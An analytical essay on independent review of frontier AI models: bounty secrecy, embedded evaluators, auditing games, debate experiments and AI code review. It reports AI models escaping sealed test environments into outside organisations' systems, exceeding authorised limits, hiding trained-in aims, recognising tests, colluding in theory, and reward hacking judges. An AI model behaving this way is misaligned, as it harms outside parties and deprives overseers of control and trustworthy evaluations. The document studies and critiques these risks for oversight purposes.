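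They also argue that the confidentiality agreements go further than safety requires. Anthropic's participants can't discuss a jailbreak without its permission, even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, findings and communications. A universal jailbreak may work on several companies' models, but the agreements don't clearly allow a participant to warn the other companies. In 2023, Levermore also warned that people who would once have posted a striking failure online might submit it privately instead, and policymakers would never hear of it.

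Anthropic doesn't impose this secrecy on people who report hacking jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to political pressure after the suspension of Fable 5. That probably played a part, but computer security researchers also customarily publish flaws after they are fixed, and instructions for making a pathogen are harder to defend against than most hacking techniques.

### Shared rules and legal protection

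Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that agreements should still cover harmful answers and full prompts, but let hunters describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed delay. Hunters could also warn governments and other affected companies. Developers would publish their grading criteria in enough detail for an expert to apply them, and would ideally let an independent expert hear appeals. These changes would address most complaints about secrecy without making weapons information public.

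Anthropic and other companies have started to develop shared criteria for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. The draft scale runs from 0 to 4 and gives higher ratings to jailbreaks that provide abilities attackers couldn't get elsewhere, work on many tasks, take little effort to use and are easy to discover. Unlike the shuttle's severity ratings, the scale accounts for likelihood, since attackers are more likely to get hold of a jailbreak that is easy to discover. Ratings can also change over time. A jailbreak that led a model to the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but would rate 0 now that every scanner detects it. Reviewers may raise the calculated rating but not lower it, which limits their ability to play down a finding, though they still decide the scores used in the calculation.

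In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report, warn all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at once, and give the companies a limited time to fix the flaw. The hunter would then receive public credit and a reward funded by the companies. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received, how severe they were and how long they took to fix. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work in software security since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process, although it depends on the companies' cooperation. A clearinghouse would have to guard its collection of working jailbreaks carefully.

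Many companies' terms of use forbid attempts to produce harmful answers, so researchers who test a model outside an approved programme can lose their accounts or be sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, meaning protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) asked the US Congress to provide this protection by law and to extend a Defense Department bounty for AI models, which covered only security holes, to unsafe behaviour.

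Klyman and colleagues argue that more testing adds no danger, because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. This is too confident, since a tester who obtains a working recipe for a weapon has created a document that someone could leak or steal. But their safe harbour would protect only people who follow strict rules, which could cover how testers handle dangerous answers. Klyman and colleagues report that some companies support the safe harbour, while several have said they won't change their practices until the government makes them.

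## Review teams in and around AI companies

Most AI bounty hunters see only a finished model with its filters on. The developer's employees and invited evaluators can also study the model's training data, its unreleased versions and the systems that monitor it. How much their findings matter depends largely on who has the authority to stop a release.

| Reviewers | Who employs them | Who pays | Who decides what they examine | Who can stop a release |
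|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red teams and safety teams | The developer | The developer | The developer's managers | The developer's leaders or board |
| Outside evaluators | A company or non-profit | The developer, or donors | The developer and the evaluator, by negotiation | The developer |
| Government institutes | A government | Taxpayers | The institute and the developer, by agreement | The developer |
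| Rival developers | The rival | The rival | The two companies, by agreement | Nobody in the 2025 trial, since the models were already public |
| Auditors under Illinois law, from 2028 | An outside organisation | Presumably the developer, which commissions the audit | The law, which requires a check on compliance | The developer, unless a court or regulator steps in |

Governments may be able to do more than the table suggests, since the United States reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 in 2026. But the institutes that test models for governments have done so with the developers' consent.

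### Internal reviewers

The closest equivalent to the shuttle's verifiers may be Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Its job is to attack both the company's methods for making models behave and the tests of those methods, to show how they could fail. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends the team as an example for a government project.

The safety and security committee of OpenAI's board can delay a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the company's restructuring, quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee. He said it had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more information had held up models many other times, and that nobody had resisted. The public doesn't know when or why the committee did this, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the delays dealt with serious faults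 or missing paperwork.

In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Internal testing can therefore lead a company to shelve a major release. But OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny at the time because its models had broken into another company's systems in July, and the same test results might have had less effect a year earlier.

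### What outsiders have found

Outside evaluators began with very little access. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested GPT-4 and an early version of Claude under secrecy agreements. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described these tests as informal trials that provided no meaningful oversight, so it asked people not to think of them as audits.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators still often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that is. In July 2026, some testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often shared one connection with other testers and soon reached its usage limit. Lawrence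 Chan, formerly of METR, said that evaluators have to stay on a company's "good side" because it gives them access voluntarily. Intermetrics was in a similar position when the shuttle programme office controlled its contract.

AI companies gave government institutes more help in 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models without any guardrails. OpenAI's work with the US institute uncovered two security holes in the company's AI agent. Its engineers first thought the holes were useless to an attacker because of other protections. Researchers then combined the holes with a known method of hijacking agents and took over another user's agent in half of their attempts. At Anthropic, the government testers' work revealed a universal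 jailbreak so serious that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching them.

These are good examples of what a second team adds, particularly the two holes that the developer's engineers had seen and dismissed. However, the accounts come from the companies themselves, which are more likely to publicise faults they have fixed.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* describes how the two rivals ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in the summer of 2025. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so that these wouldn't interfere with the tests. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when a user wanted help with something harmful. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models did less well at resisting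 jailbreaks.

A rival has the expertise to find faults and an obvious motive to do so. But each company also has a reason to be polite, because the other is reviewing its models too and both sets of results will come out at the same time. By the time the two companies published, both had released newer models that the other hadn't tested.

Some of the most useful outside work has been narrow and needed little staff time. In early 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. Later that year, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. The first took three person-weeks and the second presumably six, which suggests that the companies' own staff had missed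 a good deal.

METR also reviews arguments, such as those in the reports Anthropic publishes on the risks from its models. A February 2026 report included a section on the danger of AI speeding up AI research, and METR (2026) judged that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model, which METR considered weak because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. It would be hard to pay a bounty for this kind of finding, because METR hadn't made the model do anything wrong.

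### Auditing games

None of this shows how many faults the reviewers missed. Software managers can estimate that number by planting faults, and AI researchers do something similar in auditing games, where one team trains a flaw into a model and other teams try to find it.

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere ran the best-known auditing game in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit supposed weaknesses in the system that scores its answers during training. For example, it would add chocolate to a recipe because it had learned that the scoring system favoured chocolate. They also trained it not to admit this aim. Four teams who hadn't been told the aim had three days to investigate, and three found it. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions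 and read its answers.

This supports the evaluators' complaints about access, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the teams' abilities. The fourth team also worked under conditions much like those of an outside tester with a few days and a shared connection.

In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared two similar models, one of them flawed, in each of six rounds. A blue team had to identify the flawed model and work out what was wrong with it. The red team also offered hints.

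The first round used small models that classify pictures. The red team had put a red triangle in the corner of some training pictures so that the flawed model would label any picture with the triangle a truck. This worked about 90% of the time, while the two models' accuracy on ordinary pictures differed by only 0.4%. The blue team's best method was to alter pictures slightly in ways designed to fool a model, then compare the two models' mistakes. It identified the flawed model 82% of the time, and every time after a hint led the team to focus on trucks. But it never revealed that the triangle triggered the flaw.

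Some of the other methods did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. One chose correctly 11 times out of 15, but tossing a coin would do at least that well in about 6% of attempts. Another was right only 43% of the time.

The later rounds used language models, with mixed results. When the red team hid instructions and a user's private details in a model's setup, the blue team tricked the model into revealing all of the instructions. The blue team did worse with a model trained to claim that incurable diseases have cures. Following a hint, it asked for stories about a person with cancer, and the flawed model gave more of them happy endings, but the team didn't work out what the red team had trained the model to do. In another round, the red team tried to make a model forget Harry Potter, and the blue team noticed only after a strong hint.

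Players of these games know that there is a flaw, and in the second game they also had a sound model for comparison. A developer checking a new model has neither advantage. Planted flaws usually come from a small amount of special training, which may leave clearer traces than a bad habit a model picks up gradually. But the red team tries to conceal its flaw, while many natural flaws are not concealed. Anthropic planted a realistic kind of flaw, at least, since models do learn to exploit the way developers score them. The games are therefore better for comparing methods, or for showing how much access helps reviewers, than for estimating how many natural flaws a review would catch.

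### The incidents of 2026

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the test in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. They spent two days at OpenAI and later went back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR published their report on 26 August. They found that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

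Three people couldn't read all the material, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, considers the study incomplete for this reason. The study still gave the public far more information than it would otherwise have had, and the three were open about its weaknesses. More access, such as another month on site, would have solved only part of the problem, because they would still have needed AI to read the records, and an AI reader may have the same blind spots as the agents it is reading about.

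Testing can also hurt people outside it. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed, then entered the real systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anadolu Agency put the number of organisations at three. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models had exceeded the intended limits of tests at two outside testing partners.

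The shuttle's verifiers could crash a simulated shuttle without hurting anyone, but a reviewer who measures an AI model's hacking ability, sometimes with its safeguards lowered, may cause the harm that the review is supposed to prevent. Outside reviewers can cause such harm as easily as the developer can, so somebody independent should probably check the test environment before anyone uses it. Some evaluators also conclude that reviews have to start earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, says that a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal tests, before it is released.

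### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with "employee-like access". Reviewers could then follow a model through training and talk to the people who made it.

More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, to disclose how much access they had, and to have no other significant business with the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear procedure for escalating concerns. It suggests starting with how well a company monitors its own AI agents, what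 it permits them to do, and whether its models are aligned.

As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that trade secrets would leak, and they discussed having employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. Their fear of leaks is reasonable, since an evaluator may visit one company after another. But details of how a company trained a model can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of what is wrong with the model.

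Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work inside the company. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced four evaluators.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models |
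| SecureBio, at Anthropic | A report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, and only approved employees |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success | One training run at first |
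| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about internal models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to the original promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings. It can require them to remove narrowly defined information, but METR can object in public without revealing what was removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom.

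One of those others is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Accenture could therefore lose other income if its evaluators upset Anthropic, which is the kind of conflict the open letter's signatories wanted to rule out.

OpenAI's version is more restricted. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators and the questions they will study, but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's first assessment would cover less than METR had proposed. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research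 group, complained that nobody has access to the company's internal messages and said that talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this work, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

The most important rule for Apollo is that it can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because the finding is unfavourable. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and a public refusal would be embarrassing. Still, Boeing employees knew some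 of the most important facts about the 737 MAX, and the regulator apparently didn't. An evaluator who heard such a fact in conversation would have to find a second source or rely on the company to confirm it before publishing it.

December 2026 was too early to judge the results. Apollo's four months would end in March 2027 at the earliest. METR published reviews of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but these continued a series it had begun a year earlier, before it had an office in the company.

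### Who gains from bad news

The open letter also says that evaluators should accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings. The obvious purpose is to stop a company from paying for favorable findings, but the rule would also forbid a bounty for each fault or a bonus for a finding that delays a release. Like Holmstrom and Milgrom's employees on a fixed wage, embedded evaluators could then spend a month on a question that may produce no countable result.

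METR takes no payment from AI companies for its reviews, although they provide access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. In August 2026, METR reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its researchers can build a reputation by finding serious faults, much as security researchers do. A developer can't punish them by cutting their budget, but it can give them less access next time.

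It is less clear what employees gain by finding something that delays a release. The shuttle's verifiers at least won an argument with the developers. The recent public evidence from OpenAI is about possible penalties. The company dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. Mikita Balesni, one of the two, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders.

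According to Mowshowitz, the three had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing them, its remaining employees can't easily verify that, and their safest course is to tell evaluators less. If fear leads them to do so, access to staff becomes less useful to evaluators.

### What companies have to do

Nearly all of this is voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. No law enforces the accord. OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They probably do, but a promise to work with an evaluator leaves largely open what the evaluator may see, and a company could keep that promise by hiring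 a friendly firm for a few weeks.

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, a law that will require some AI companies to commission independent audits and publish summaries of them, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 and applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

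These audits check compliance, so like the railway auditor in the opening example, they may miss dangers that the rules don't mention. They could still make adversarial review more reliable. If a developer has promised to let outsiders attack its safeguards before each release, an auditor can check whether it did.

Auditors will also need a way to examine models without revealing their methods. A developer who knows the questions can train a model to answer them well, and the results are then a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. MINT Research describes a pilot in which an outside evaluator tested Google's model with questions Google couldn't see.

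### A separate team to estimate risk

Hastings-Woodhouse considers a more drastic arrangement, in which the US government takes over development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. She takes no position on whether this would be wise, but recommends two separate review bodies if it happens. An internal audit team would check that the project follows its safety rules and look for gaps in those rules. A risk-monitoring team would estimate how likely the project is to cause a catastrophe.

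The idea for the second team comes from a 1983 National Research Council report about hazardous chemicals. The report distinguished assessing a risk, which should be a matter of fact, from managing it, which involves deciding how much danger is acceptable. People who do both may adjust their estimate to suit the decision they prefer. The Council feared that separate teams would stop talking to each other, so it didn't recommend splitting the staff. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes in AGI justify the split, with weekly meetings to share information.

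The project would have to stop at several checkpoints, including before training a model, after the first stage of training, before using the model internally and before giving it more permissions. At each one, the technical teams would have to argue that it was safe to continue, and the risk team would report the probability of each serious harm. The project could proceed only if a supermajority of a board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, approved.

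The risk team would also forecast several steps ahead, because small risks accumulate. Suppose the board accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe at each of four checkpoints, for five models in a row. The chance of getting through all 20 checkpoints safely is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the board has accepted about an 18% chance of catastrophe without approving more than 1% at any checkpoint.

The proposal's weakness is that nobody knows how to calculate the 1%. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that experts disagree enormously about the danger and have no established methods for forecasting it. The team's estimates would also be hard to check, because the project would probably survive whether the risk was 1% or 10%, so an optimistic forecaster could go uncorrected for years. The risk team would still belong to the project, and the pressure to be optimistic would be strong if leaders believed that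 China was close behind.

For that reason, the power to stop work may be more valuable than the estimates. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends letting any staff member who fears an imminent and extreme risk trigger a short halt. Extending it would require more senior approval. An engineer who noticed something alarming wouldn't first have to persuade a manager or estimate the probability of harm.

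## How AI systems differ from flight software

The shuttle's verifiers had a detailed specification to test against and a program that changed slowly. They could usually trace a fault to particular lines of code, and when they disagreed with the developers, they could often find out who was right by checking a requirement or simulating a flight. AI companies can create similar conditions for the ordinary software around a model, but doing so for the model itself is much harder.

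| Condition | Software around a model | A trained model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A detailed specification | Possible for most parts | Broad principles and examples |
| Slow change | Possible, if the company accepts delays | Any round of training may change any behaviour |
| Faults that people can locate and repair | Usually | Hard to locate, and repairs are unreliable |
| A referee who can say who is right | Usually, by running a test | Only for some kinds of failure |

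### The software around a model

An AI company writes ordinary code to train models, control which employees can copy them, and confine them during tests. Engineers can specify exactly what this code must do. For example, they can require that no program in a test environment connect to the internet, and a review team can check this by trying to connect.

Faults in this code can do as much harm as faults in the model. In 2026, Claude models entered other organisations' systems from supposedly sealed test environments. Verifiers who had attacked those environments first might have found the gaps without knowing how the models worked. Similarly, if a programmer swaps two labels in the code that scores a model's answers, training will reward the answers people disliked. A careful reader could find that one-line mistake.

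Filters fall somewhere between flight software and the AI models they guard. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are also trained models, but their job is narrower, so they are easier to specify and quicker to repair.

### The trained model

A developer can write principles for a model's behaviour, but can't list the right response to every message. Suppose a user who claims to be a nurse asks what dose of a painkiller is lethal. One reviewer considers a direct answer a fault because the user may want to kill someone, while another considers a refusal a fault because a real nurse may need to know. Reviewers of the shuttle's software would have looked for a requirement that settled the question, or asked NASA to write one. AI reviewers often have to rely on judgement, even on narrow subjects such as whether a jailbreak counts as universal.

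Slow change made the shuttle's software easier to check, because a verifier could list every line that differed from the last flight. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) recommend that systems that must almost never fail have simple designs that change as little as possible from ones people already trust. Training an AI model, by contrast, adjusts a huge collection of numbers at once. A developer who trains a model to refuse more questions about poisons may find that it has also become less helpful about medicines, and nobody can list in advance which other answers will change.

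This also makes repairs hard to trust. After the robot arm stopped during training, the shuttle group searched its program for the same kind of calculation and found eight more cases. An AI model has no equivalent lines of code to search for. The developer can train it on examples of correct behaviour, but it may learn to behave well only in similar cases. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that running the program for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a repair. An AI model that changes every few months may not run long enough between changes to provide that confidence.

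Some failures are still easy to judge. If a jailbreak produces instructions for a weapon, an expert can read them and say whether they would work. It is much harder to settle whether a model has hidden aims or whether a company's argument about risk is sound. Such disputes will probably become harder to judge as models come to know more than people do.

### Why finding no fault proves little

Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of its uses. The chance that it passes *n* separate tests is

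(1 − *p*)^*n*

With 3,000 tests, this chance is about 5% when *p* is 0.1%. The rule of thumb used earlier for the shuttle's flights comes from the same calculation. After *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If people use the model a billion times, a rate of 0.1% would mean a million failures. The true number could be far smaller, but these tests can't show that it is. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion uses would take three billion tests.

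Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result for a program that runs continuously. If an observer knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000 hours. Using such tests to confirm the failure rates that regulators expect of airliners would take over 100,000 years. Anyone who believes a program's failure rate is that low must therefore have good reasons before the tests begin. AI developers have less to base such a belief on than the shuttle's engineers, who had a detailed specification and a long record of past faults but still couldn't establish a precise rate.

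Removing faults as they appear helps less and less, because testers tend to find the most frequent ones first. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fault that rare is unlikely to show up on a single computer, but a million copies of a program running at once accumulate 5,000 years of running in less than two days.

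All of these calculations assume that the tests resemble normal use. Attackers look for inputs that the testers didn't try, and once one of them finds a jailbreak, thousands of others can copy it. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. If a model recognises 99% of 3,000 tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 30 or so provide evidence of how it behaves in normal use, and nobody would know which ones they are. The upper limit on its failure rate is then about 10% instead of 0.1%.

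Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerns the software that runs the tests and whatever decides if each result is correct. AI developers can run millions of automated tests, but if they use another model as the grader and it never detects a certain kind of failure, extra tests won't reveal it.

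A good record doesn't provide much reassurance either. If a method of development has succeeded *n* times out of *n* and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper puts the chance of success next time at

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

After five safe models, this formula gives a 6/7 chance that the sixth will be safe, which leaves a 14% chance that it won't be. The formula assumes that the next product is similar to the previous ones. A new AI model may be able to do dangerous things that no earlier model could, so even this estimate may be too optimistic.

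### Christiano's two teams

If tests can't show whether a system is safe, someone has to judge the arguments that it is. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered how to do this when the people making the arguments are smarter than the judge. In Arbital's *Adversarial collaboration*, he imagines an employer who hires brilliant and ruthless people to design an AI. The employer can test the design, but the designers might build an AI that shares their own values and only appears to share the employer's. Paying them for a convincing proposal encourages them to persuade the employer whether or not the proposal is right.

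Christiano therefore suggests hiring two teams. Team A proposes an idea, and team B earns a reward for persuading the employer that it is bad. He wants B to be smarter than A, to have more time, and ideally to see A's thoughts, so that A can't easily mislead anyone. If both teams are AI systems, they might share the same mental state. The employees represent AI systems throughout, and the employer represents the people who have to control them.

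B may find some flaw in every idea or invent one. Christiano would let A reply to criticism and require B to find a significant flaw. If B says the problem is serious but too subtle to explain, or tries to frighten the employer, the employer can declare a tie, rejecting the idea without paying B.

The tie rule protects the employer from vague warnings, but it also changes what B looks for. Suppose B knows of a real flaw that the employer has a 20% chance of understanding, and could invent one that the employer has a 40% chance of believing. If the reward is the same, B does better to present the invented flaw. The tie rule helps only if the employer notices that something is wrong with B's explanation, and an employer who could always do that would hardly need B.

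Collusion is a greater danger. Team B might go easy on an idea it wants the employer to accept, and Team A might propose such an idea because it expects B to go easy on it. Christiano proposes offering rewards large enough that both teams care more about winning than about what happens to the idea. This could work if the idea is a computer chip layout, but if it is an AI that would give both teams lasting power, they may value that power more than any reward the employer can offer.

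Christiano would also hire a new team A after each rejection. Otherwise A could earn more by submitting a flawed plan first and a better one later. With AI systems, the new team may be another copy of the same model. Replacing the team would still remove that incentive, but the new copy would have the same habits and blind spots as the old one.

Christiano compares two ways of rewarding A. If A is rewarded for plans that sound good at first, it has no reason to fix flaws that are hard to spot, so B may reject many plans. If A's plans must survive B's criticism to earn the reward, A will fix more flaws but may also learn to design plans whose problems B can't explain. Christiano prefers the first method if it works. The employer could repeat this method a few times and learn from each rejection, though too many rounds would eventually favour plans that happen to get past that employer.

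A third team, C, might combine the advantages. In one version, A tries to propose a plan that withstands B's criticism, and C then looks for anything B missed. C is better equipped than the others, but its verdict doesn't affect A's payoff, so A has no reason to design a plan around C. In the other version, C coaches the employer before A makes a proposal, and is penalised if the employer accepts a plan that B later shows to be bad. Both versions depend on the employer to recognise a good argument. Christiano says that none of these ideas is a complete solution.

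### Experiments with weaker judges

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applies a similar idea to training AI. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. In theory, if both systems play as well as possible, the judge can settle questions far harder than they could answer alone. This depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie.

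Early experiments with debate had mixed results. Debate helped most when debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. That is useful, but it doesn't show that hearing both sides helps a judge follow a difficult argument, which a judge of AI safety would usually have to do.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. In one group, participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, where a single copy argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

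The improvement is encouraging but less impressive than it looks. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may be a return to the average. After the arguments, it scored only about nine points higher than the comparison group. Judging from the percentages, each group probably had fewer than a hundred people, so a gap that size could easily be due to chance. The judges were still wrong about 42% of the time after a debate.

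Voting among several judges raised accuracy to as much as 65.3%, but discussion after the debate added nothing. Accuracy also rose, from 61.3% to 75%, when Carro and colleagues kept only the judgements that people were at least 85% sure of, which were just over a quarter of the total. This gives some support to Christiano's ties, since an employer who refused to decide when unsure would make fewer mistakes. But the employer would turn down most proposals and still be wrong about a quarter of the rest.

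AI judges benefited less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while a small open model, Gemma-3-4b, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other models hardly changed. When three copies of one model discussed a case, an outnumbered judge that was right changed sides 25.8% of the time, while one that was wrong changed sides 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, outnumbered judges changed sides more often when they were wrong than when they were right, most clearly with seven judges.

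Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They had a stronger model solve programming or logic problems, a critic agree or disagree with each solution, and a weaker model judge it. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly repeated the critic's opinion. The experiment covered only five pairings, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so it can't show which matters more.

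A single criticism gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. If this holds in other settings, a company could get much of what Christiano wanted by paying for one good objection and a judge to check it.

Training with a critic, much like paying B, gives the critic an incentive to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. When the model presented its answers alone, it learned to fool the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic, whose reward rose as the judge rejected more answers, largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge, so the critic closed 45% of the gap to the answer key.

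But the critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long answers. In early trials without a word limit, its criticisms got much longer and it won almost every time. Limiting criticisms to 150 words solved the problem, although some real flaws may need a longer explanation. The researchers could see what was going wrong because the mathematics problems had known answers, but a company has no known answers to check against when it assesses whether its most advanced model is safe.

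### AI models as reviewers

Examining every part of a large system is rarely practical for people. AI reviewers may change that, because they can read every line of a program overnight and repeat the work after each change. Companies increasingly need this help because AI also writes code faster than people can check it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, developers were submitting 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People commented on 21% of changes, down from 39%.

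People still commented on more changes in total because there were more changes to review. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11% of the original volume to 32% of a volume three times as large. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the extra load can tire developers and lead them to skim or skip reviews. It also quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its AI agents, which forbid people to review the code.

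At the company they studied, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, but they say they can't rule out hidden costs. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, or seem to need more quick fixes. However, these measures mostly catch problems that somebody notices soon, whereas the fault that delayed the shuttle's first launch had been in the software for more than two years.

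The main objection to replacing people with AI reviewers is that models make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and measured the correlation between their errors, which would be 0 if the errors were independent and 1 if they always coincided. For *n* models with an average correlation *ρ*, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

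*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

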